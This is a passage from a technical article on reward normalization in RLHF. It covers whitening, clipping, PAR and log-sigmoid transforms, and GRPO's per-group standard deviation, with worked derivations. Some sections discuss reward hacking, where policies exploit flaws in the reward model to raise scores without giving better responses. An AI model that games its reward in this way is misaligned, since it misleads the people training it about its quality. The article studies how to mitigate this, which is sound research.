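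Whitening does not replace score normalization, because it acts after the code has combined the score with the KL penalty. It divides both by the same standard deviation, so their ratio does not change. If a new reward model's scores are four times as large, the KL penalty is still a quarter as strong relative to them after whitening.

Reward whitening makes PPO's critic harder to reuse after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used the critic to guide a search over possible next tokens, which required adding its predictions to raw rewards. A critic trained on whitened rewards has learned from returns with a different scale in every batch, so the right conversion to the raw reward scale is unknown. For two of their tasks, Liu and colleagues retrained the models with whitening turned off. For a chatbot trained with whitening, they had to use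 an approximation that leaves out the KL penalty during the search.

They distinguish whitening from score normalization, whose two constants come from the initial policy and stay fixed throughout PPO. But they describe whitening only as rescaling the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, while the code also changes the rewards in another way.

### A term that grows with length

Rearranging the formula for whitened rewards shows what happens to each token:

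$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t-m}{s}+m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The function subtracts m before dividing, which removes m/s from every reward, but it adds back only m. Unless s is 1 or m is 0, a constant remains on each token. With γ = 1, a response of T tokens whose original return is G now has the return

$$\tilde G = \frac{G}{s} + T\,m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The second term is proportional to length, so it causes the same problem as adding a constant to the reward at every step in the robot's building. Adding the mean back undoes only part of the subtraction, so it does not fully prevent this problem. This follows from the arithmetic in the code, and the 2019 experiments could not have revealed it, for a reason given below.

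Take three responses of 40, 50 and 60 tokens. Each has a score of 1 at its last token, and the KL terms are zero. The 150 rewards add up to 3, so m is 0.02. The variance is 0.02 − 0.0004 = 0.0196, so s is 0.14. A score of 1 becomes 7.14, and every token adds 0.02 × (1 − 7.14) = −0.123. With γ and λ both equal to 1, the returns from the first token are:

| Length | Return before whitening | After whitening, all scores +1 | After whitening, all scores −1 |
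|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | ±1 | 2.23 | −2.23 |
| 50 tokens | ±1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60 tokens | ±1 | −0.23 | 0.23 |

The reward model gives the three responses the same score, but after whitening the shortest has by far the highest return. If all the scores are −1 instead, m is −0.02 and the longest response has the highest return. The direction of the preference thus depends on the sign of the average reward. Adding a constant to all scores is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but with reward whitening it can change that sign and turn a preference for short responses into one for long responses.

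Another way to write the same return makes the preference easier to understand:

$$\tilde G = mT + \frac{G-mT}{s}$$

mT is the return a response of T tokens would have at the batch's average reward per token. Whitening magnifies the difference between mT and the actual return. In the example, mT is 0.8 for a 40-token response and 1.2 for a 60-token response, so if both have a return of 1, the shorter one is above average for its length and the longer one is below. A response needs about m(1−s) more points for each extra token to make up for its length, which is 0.017 here, or about 0.34 points for 20 extra tokens.

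The bias would reverse again if s exceeded 1, but this requires very large scores. When nearly all the reward comes at the last token, s exceeds 1 only if the average squared score is greater than roughly the number of tokens in a response.

Later steps do not remove the length term. Whitening the advantages keeps their order, and setting λ to 0.95, as Huang and colleagues did, does not help either. Once the critic has learned to predict whitened returns, its prediction includes the expected penalty for the remaining tokens. When m is positive, a token that ends the response early avoids this penalty and receives a higher advantage.

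In the 2019 experiments, the extra term had no effect on the choice between responses, because the code always sampled a fixed number of tokens, continuing past any end-of-text token. On the style tasks, every response had exactly 24 tokens. When T is fixed, the extra term is the same for every response, and a critic can learn it from the token's position. The problem appears only when responses vary in length, as in most later work.

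### What happens to padding

Code that trains on responses of different lengths usually pads them to fit a rectangular array. The whiten function in Hugging Face's post cannot exclude this padding, which caused no trouble in 2019 because the responses had none. Huang and colleagues print the same function for their summaries, which do vary in length, so its effect there depends on how the surrounding code handles padding before and after the call.

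Suppose the three responses with scores of 1 sit in an array with 60 positions each, and the padding has a reward of 0. There are three plausible treatments, and they give these returns:

| Treatment of padding | 40 tokens | 50 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute m and s from real tokens only | 2.23 | 1.00 | −0.23 |
| Include padding in m and s, then reset it to 0 | 3.27 | 2.14 | 1.00 |
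| Include padding in m and s, and leave it in the returns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Masking the padding correctly still leaves a length preference. Counting the padding looks like a mistake, but it is the only treatment that removes the preference, because it gives every response the same length again.

A mask is still the right choice for whitening advantages, because padding would distort the mean and standard deviation. verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, whitens advantages using a mask that selects the response tokens. Like Baselines, it whitens them only after computing the critic's targets, so the whitening adds no length term to the returns.

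### Shorter summaries in the N+ replication

Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening by using PPO to train their three sizes of model to summarize Reddit posts, with and without whitening. Each run used a million sampled summaries. Each batch had 512 summaries of at most 53 tokens and formed a single minibatch, so m and s were computed over the whole batch. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each model's summary was better than the human-written one.

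Huang and colleagues found that models trained with reward whitening produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. When they compared summaries of similar length, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening, so the lower overall preference rate alone doesn't show that whitening made the summaries worse.

Both results can hold because the win rate of PPO summaries, as judged by GPT-3.5, rose with their length. Whether GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or longer summaries are better, a change that only shortens the summaries would lower the overall win rate. In the main results, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time.

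The length term predicts shorter summaries if the average reward is positive, as it probably was for much of the training. On the two posts for which the 1B reference model's summaries scored −3.4 and −4.0, the PPO model's scored 2.9 and 1.3. If the batch averages also rose from negative to positive, whitening would have favoured longer summaries at first and shorter ones later.

A rough calculation suggests the effect could be large enough to matter. If summaries are about 35 tokens long, scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.7, and the KL terms are negligible, then m is 0.086, s is 0.58, and each extra token must raise the score by about 0.036 points to break even. A summary that is ten tokens longer must therefore score 0.36 points higher, about a fifth of the standard deviation. PPO could exploit a steady incentive of this size over a million samples.

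The experiment does not prove that the length term caused the change, because whitening also enlarges the returns. In the calculation above, a score of 3 becomes 5.2 before the length term. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are on the scale of the raw scores, and the limit of 0.2 in the clipped critic loss is more restrictive when returns are larger. Both could slow the critic's learning, which might affect length in some other way. And if the code had left whitened padding in the returns, the length term could not have shortened the summaries.

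A cleaner test would divide the rewards by s without subtracting the mean, which would keep the change of scale but remove the length term. If the summaries were still shorter, something other than the length term would have to be the cause.

Two of the 1B runs show that the KL coefficient can matter more than whitening. The policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and reached a higher total reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for a divergence of 85 nats is only 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores rose by more than that.

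### A difference between two versions of Adam

The replication of the 2019 code also found that the small constant ε in the Adam optimizer affected training. With the same setting, PyTorch's effective ε starts at about 1/30 of the chosen value and grows towards it, while TensorFlow's stays constant. PyTorch therefore takes larger steps early in training if the gradients are small.

Hugging Face's team compared the two versions on the same recorded responses and rewards. After two epochs of updates, PyTorch's version had moved the policy about six times as far from its starting point, measured by approximate KL divergence, and PPO had clipped the probability ratio 4.4 times as often. Final performance was similar with the smallest GPT-2 model, but with GPT-2 XL the larger steps led to spikes in KL divergence, which reached 17.5 nats in one run.

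A difference in ε alone changed the course of training, so one cannot fully rely on Adam to cancel a change in reward scale.

Hugging Face's current PPO trainer makes reward whitening optional and leaves it off by default. In a benchmark run with whitening off, GPT-4o mini preferred 64.7 percent of the trained 1B model's summaries, compared with 33.0 percent of the reference model's.

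## Testing control tricks on reward-model scores, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's early RLHF code took its normalization constants from the reference model and kept them fixed while the policy trained. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) instead tried the tricks used for Atari games and robotics, including normalizing with statistics that change during training. They trained a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters on 28,000 prompts, sampling 128 responses at a time and updating the model in batches of 32.

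With plain PPO, reward scores kept rising and the losses settled, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The responses grew longer and their perplexity fell, meaning the model had become more certain of each next token. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail. Zheng and colleagues call this failure "pattern collapse". They therefore compared the tricks by KL divergence, perplexity and length as well as by reward.

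### Three tricks on a 7B model

They tested reward scaling as in OpenAI Baselines, advantage whitening followed by clipping, and a clipped form of score normalization:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The paper credits this formula to DQN, although DQN clipped its rewards without standardizing them.

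In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, reward scaling made no visible difference to the training curves, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found it necessary for the best results on simulated robots. The critic's starting point may explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues' explanation is that scaling makes up for a critic whose first outputs are too small, but Zheng and colleagues started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so its outputs were already about the size of the scores. In another experiment they started the critic with a random output layer and got similar final results, but those runs used normalized scores, so they don't test this explanation.

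Clipping had a clearer effect. With the limit δ set to 0.3, training was steadier than with plain PPO, but KL divergence and the other measures still rose slowly, which the team took as a sign that collapse would come later. Runs with different limits looked alike at first, but those with looser limits later moved further from the starting model and reached higher rewards. Again, higher rewards did not mean that people preferred the responses, so the reward curve cannot be used to choose δ.

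Clipping the advantages tightly worked much like clipping the scores but was harder to tune. Combining tricks sometimes made results worse, because changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss interfered with each other. Zheng and colleagues recommend applying the tricks only to the scores, with a fairly loose clipping limit. They support these choices with training curves, not human preference rates for each setting.

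### What a limit of 0.3 does

If the normalized scores follow a normal distribution, clipping them to ±0.3 gives about 38 percent of responses a score of +0.3 and another 38 percent a score of −0.3. The clipped scores have a correlation of 0.96 with a reward that is +1 above the mean and −1 below it.

A response 0.4 standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one 4 standard deviations above it. As with clipped rewards in Atari games, the learner mostly maximizes how often it does well, regardless of the margin. This removes the incentive to reach extreme scores, where a reward model is least reliable, but it also means that a good response is rewarded almost as much as an excellent one.

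The effect depends on where μ comes from. If the code computes μ and σ once, from the reference model's responses, and training then raises the average score by two standard deviations, about 96 percent of responses would be at the upper limit, and the policy could gain little more reward. If μ instead follows the policy, about half of the responses always fall below it, so training keeps pushing scores higher. This may be why clipping only delayed the collapse.

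### PPO-max and its drifting penalty

Zheng and colleagues combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called PPO-max:

1. Start the critic as a copy of the reward model and train it before the policy.
2. Standardize each new group of scores with the mean and variance of past scores, and clip the result.
3. Subtract a KL penalty at every token.
4. Update with a clipped critic loss, gradient clipping and a small store of recent responses, and add a loss term on ordinary pretraining text.

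Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the English PPO-max model in 62 percent of comparisons and its starting model in 5 percent. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44 and 30 percent. These comparisons show that the whole recipe worked, but not how much score normalization contributed. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the success to constraints on the policy, above all the KL penalty.

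Clipping and the KL penalty together limit how far a policy can move from the reference model and still benefit, a limit that doesn't exist with unclipped scores. The reference model has no KL penalty, and with δ = 0.3 no policy can score more than 0.6 points above it. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the value in the paper's KL experiment, the penalty exceeds any possible gain once a policy is more than 12 nats away.

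The historical statistics also change the strength of the penalty during training. Leaving out the clip, the reward at time t is

$$\frac{r-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(r-\mu_t-\beta\sigma_t\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The KL coefficient in raw score points is βσ_t. If the standard deviation σ_t falls from 2 to 1 because the responses become more uniform, the penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.05 raw points per nat with β fixed at 0.05. If a collapse gives the scores a long tail, σ_t grows and the penalty becomes stricter. The running mean causes a smaller problem. It keeps the average normalized score near zero, so a plot of that average can look flat while the raw scores climb.

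### The log-sigmoid transformation

A hard limit treats all scores beyond it alike and all scores within it as equally trustworthy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smooth alternative from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained model to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good:

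$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, RLHF has this target if its reward u is the logarithm of P(good). A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons already supplies that probability, since it predicts that y beats the reference response with probability σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reward for training is therefore

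$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

The transform is almost linear far below the reference, so improving a poor response raises its transformed score by nearly as much as its raw score. The curve flattens far above the reference. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01.

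The reference score must depend on the prompt, because pairwise training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of each prompt's scores as the reference, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they used the scores of variations of "I can't answer that". Clipping around a single mean for all prompts ignores the differences in zero point between prompts.

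The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with many values of the KL penalty weight β, and compared policies at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Because the divergences were matched, these gains can't be explained by the transformation merely acting as a stronger KL penalty. The policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on habits that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a doctor or a therapist.

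Neither half of the transformation helped alone. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, since it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. The log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 did worse than raw scores.

The transformation also makes it easier to add two rewards. A response with a 0.9 probability of beating the references on helpfulness and a 0.9 probability on harmlessness has the same total raw score as one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. After the transformation, the balanced response has the higher total.

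### Bounded rewards against reward hacking

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a terrible response can still produce a large negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for limits on both sides. Reward hacking means that a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to score highly without giving better responses. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm and averages over M reference responses:

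$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right)$$

This is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the starting model. It lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 at the start of training, where the sigmoid is steepest. The default was ten reference responses from the starting model per prompt, but using just one worked about as well.

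Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples and compared PAR with other ways of processing the score. Each row below shows the model after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10:

| Reward used by PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
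| No PPO (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one running deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Neither standardizing nor clipping the scores prevented the collapse. In both cases, the responses became more than three times as long as the starting model's. Standardization only shifts and rescales the scores, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can push them. Clipping limited the scores at any given moment, but the clipping range moved up with the running mean.

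The success of minimum–maximum rescaling is harder to explain by the shape of the reward, because this rescaling is also linear. It divides by the whole range of scores seen so far, which is much larger than the standard deviation. If that range is 15 points, the KL coefficient of 0.005 in these runs has the same effect as 0.075 on raw scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores also improved the win rate, so part of the benefit of bounded rewards may come from a stronger KL penalty.

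The same calculation applies to the curved transformations. Dividing 0.005 by the slope of the curve gives the coefficient that would produce the same tradeoff on raw scores, for small changes around a given score:

| Score minus reference | PAR reward | Equivalent coefficient, PAR | Equivalent coefficient, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
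| 2 | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both curves apply a light penalty near the reference and a heavy one far above it, which a single coefficient cannot do. Whitening the advantages, as this PPO code does, does not remove the tradeoff. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile as its reference here too, so its penalty became heavy only at higher scores, which could explain why it did worse than PAR. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one by Wang and colleagues, would show how much the curve's shape contributes.

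It makes sense to penalize the highest scores more because they are a poor guide to quality. The reward model's predicted preference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic, which has smaller and less variable returns to learn. Their theorem limits the variance of the return to 1/(1−γ)², which is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. A much tighter limit follows from the reward's range, since a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, excluding any KL terms.

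The paper's 2026 revision also reports experiments with four base models on Anthropic's dialogue data. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. PAR prevented both failures. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. That fits the critic explanation, but GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, which undoes some of the sigmoid's compression.

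PAR did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage was keeping the win rate high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, often did as well or better. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached a win rate of about 74 percent, while GRPO with PAR ended near 62 percent.

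### When the usual score depends on position

All these methods assume one score per response. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores each short segment of text in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. A new segment begins wherever the next token is hard to predict. Openings such as greetings usually get low scores, so normalizing with the mean and standard deviation of all segments makes those scores strongly negative.

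Yin and colleagues let both statistics depend on the position p of a segment, from just above 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end:

$$\mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma$$

They fitted the four constants on 60,000 examples of preference data and then trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using PPO:

| Normalization | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
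|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| Mean and deviation of all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Mean and deviation of last segments | 20.3% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Dependent on position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

The model scored 18.9 percent, 25.1 percent and 7.33 before PPO. PPO with global statistics left it slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks, and did no better overall than PPO with unmodified reward scores.

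Yin and colleagues' explanation is that global statistics discourage necessary openings and produce an "impolite" model, but the raw scores discourage them too. Suppose a greeting and two further segments score −1, 0.26 and 1, each the expected score for its position. Dropping the greeting raises the sum of the raw scores by 1. If the global mean of 0.09 is subtracted from each segment, the sum rises by 1.09. With position-dependent means it rises by only 0.52, which comes from the second segment moving to an earlier position, where the expected score is lower.

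Position-dependent normalization changes the optimization target, which seems to help in this case. It does not remove the effect of length, since adding or dropping a segment still changes the total reward. Dividing by different standard deviations also changes how much each part of a response counts, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of subtracting different means.

### Accurate rewards with small differences

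Compressing scores can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how much a reward varies among the responses that the current policy gives to one prompt. If that variance is small, the policy gradient is small too, even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

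$$\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is computed under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. Making it 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models on its choices, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing their order. All were normalized to a common scale. Four of the rewards had these properties for the initial policy, Pythia-2.8B:

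| Reward | Variance within prompts | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Stand-in for human judgment | 0.256 | 100% |
| Stand-in with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did, even as measured by the stand-in. For roughly the first two epochs, training on one of the weaker models improved the policy more than training on the stand-in did. After one epoch, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, across only a handful of rewards. With longer training, the policies trained on weaker models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse through reward hacking.

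Multiplying all the scores by a constant c does not solve the problem, even though it multiplies their variance by c², because it amplifies the noise in the sampled gradients as much as the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the pattern. Adam would cancel much of the factor anyway. Score normalization does not solve the problem either, because its single standard deviation also includes differences between prompts.

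A tight clip can even create the problem. In the earlier example, the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and about 3.2 overall. If a prompt's average score is 3 points above the overall mean, clipping at 0.3 overall standard deviations above that mean gives about 98 percent of its responses the same reward. The policy then learns almost nothing from that prompt, even if the reward model ranks the responses well. PAR avoids this at the start by comparing each response with references for the same prompt, but it compresses differences once the policy scores far above them. The difference between responses scoring 4 and 5 points above the reference shrinks from 1 to 0.011, which slows learning if the reward model is right about that difference and protects the policy if it is wrong.

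## Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's responses, 2023 to 2026

Score normalization uses the same standard deviation for all prompts, so a prompt whose responses get similar scores produces small updates. Normalizing each prompt's scores with their own mean and standard deviation makes update sizes more even across prompts, but it also changes how much each prompt counts in training.

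In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) subtracted each prompt's mean reward and divided by its standard deviation. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), trained Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, on rewards such as the compressed image's file size or a predicted rating of the image's beauty. Some subjects probably compress better than others regardless of the model, and subtracting a per-prompt mean removes that difference. In the file-size tasks, each round produced 256 images for prompts drawn from a list of 398 animals, too few to estimate a mean and standard deviation for each prompt, so the code kept running statistics for every prompt across rounds.

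### The GRPO advantage

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics. PPO needs a critic, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces it with a comparison among several responses to the same question:

1. Sample a group of G responses from the current policy. Shao and colleagues used 64.
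2. Give each response a reward R_i.
3. Subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Unlike DDPO's running averages, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt's current responses always describe the current policy. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to one prompt's rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that multiplies them. This suits reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

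In a second version of GRPO, a reward model scores every reasoning step. GRPO then standardizes all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores from that point on. Subtracting the mean changes the target, as it did for the robot in the building, because responses have different numbers of steps. Suppose a group contains two responses, one with two steps that score 0.8 each and another with four steps that score 0.6 each. Their total scores are 1.6 and 2.4, but after the step scores are standardized, the totals are +2.8 and −2.8.

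Shao and colleagues used learned reward models. DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, and Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists its binary rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, among the reasons for its success. With such rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group are correct. For groups of eight they are:

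| Correct answers | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Right answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Responses with the rarer outcome always get advantages of larger magnitude. Dividing by a standard deviation computed with G−1 instead of G makes the advantages about 6 percent smaller.

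### Subtracting the mean is harmless

Like the batch mean in advantage whitening, the group mean includes the very value it is subtracted from. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing each response with the average b_i of the other G−1. The two methods differ only by a constant factor, as both Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show. Since μ = (R_i + (G−1)b_i)/G,

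$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

With one correct answer in eight, the leave-one-out advantage of the correct answer is 1 − 0 = 1, and 7/8 of that is the 0.875 in the table. For a wrong answer it is 0 − 1/7, and 7/8 of that is −0.125. The baseline b_i does not depend on response i, so it adds no bias. The factor 7/8 is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. Any change in the optimization target must therefore come from dividing by the standard deviation.

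### The update from one group

Let s_i be the gradient of log π_θ(y_i | x), the direction that makes response y_i more likely. Suppose k of the G answers are correct, with 0 < k < G. Write s̄₊ for the average of s_i over the correct answers and s̄₋ for the average over the wrong ones. The mean reward is k/G, so

$$\sigma^2=\frac kG\left(1-\frac kG\right)=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

A correct answer has the advantage (G−k)/(Gσ) and a wrong one −k/(Gσ). Adding up the k correct and the G−k wrong answers gives the group's update:

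$$g=\frac1G\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right]$$

The two averages have coefficients of opposite sign and equal size, k(G−k)/(G²σ), which equals σ because k(G−k)/G² is σ². The update is therefore σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), the group's standard deviation times the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. Without the division, the update is σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋). Bay and Yearick prove this for any group size and call it the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already written the same formula in terms of the group's success rate.

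The result leaves out the KL term and any division by response length. It holds for the first update on each batch, before PPO's limit on probability ratios can apply. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the limit didn't affect their training.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update. This is exact in their one-parameter model, where the contrast is always 1. In a language model, the length of the contrast differs between prompts, and the contrast is noisier when the group contains only one correct or only one wrong answer.

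### From average success to the arcsine

The contrast can be expressed through p, the probability that the policy answers this prompt correctly. Two facts are enough. Only correct answers have a reward of 1, so the gradient of p is p times the expected value of s over correct answers. And the expected value of s over all answers is zero, which is also why a baseline adds no bias. Together they give

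$$\mathbb E[s\mid\text{right}]=\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \mathbb E[s\mid\text{wrong}]=-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p},\qquad \text{difference}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a large group, σ approaches √(p(1−p)). The update without division is then

$$p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\nabla p$$

so training raises the average success probability, as intended. With division it is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right)$$

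The last step uses the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, which is 2 · 1/√(1−p) · 1/(2√p). With large groups, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived this, and so did Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

Statisticians have long used the same function to make the noise in an estimated proportion roughly independent of the proportion. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect here, because it gives the advantages in every mixed group a mean square of exactly 1.

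The new target can rank two policies differently than their average success rates do. Suppose policy A solves one problem 60 percent of the time and another 1 percent, while policy B solves them 50 and 10 percent of the time. A has the higher average success rate, 30.5 percent against 30. But the average of 2 arcsin √p is 0.99 for A and 1.11 for B, so B ranks higher under GRPO.

The derivation requires right-or-wrong rewards. For other rewards, no function of the average reward takes the place of the arcsine, according to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026).

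### Small groups soften the change

The arcsine describes very large groups. Davis and Recht also derive the exact target for a group of any size, and their formula gives the weight that training puts on a small rise in p. These are the weights relative to a prompt with p = 0.5:

| Success probability | No division | Division, groups of 2 | Division, groups of 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
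| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

With two responses per prompt, division doubles the advantages in every mixed group from ±0.5 to ±1, so the objective is still average success. With eight, a prompt that the model almost never solves gets about 1.4 times the weight of one it solves half the time. The weight stays bounded because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or 2.65. The weight grows without limit as p approaches 0 only in the large-group formula.

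Implementations add a constant to σ to avoid division by zero. Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant moves the target back towards average success.

### Which prompts get the largest updates

In GRPO, the rare answer to a very easy or very hard prompt gets a larger advantage than any answer to an evenly split prompt, but the average absolute value of the group's advantages is smaller. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven are −0.38, so the average absolute value is 0.66. If four are correct, it is 1. A common description of GRPO misses this difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, states that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only of the rare answers.

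The coefficients on the contrast between right and wrong answers follow the same pattern:

| Correct answers out of 8 | With division (σ) | Without division (σ²) | Relative to an even split, with division | Relative to an even split, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 97% | 94% |
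| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

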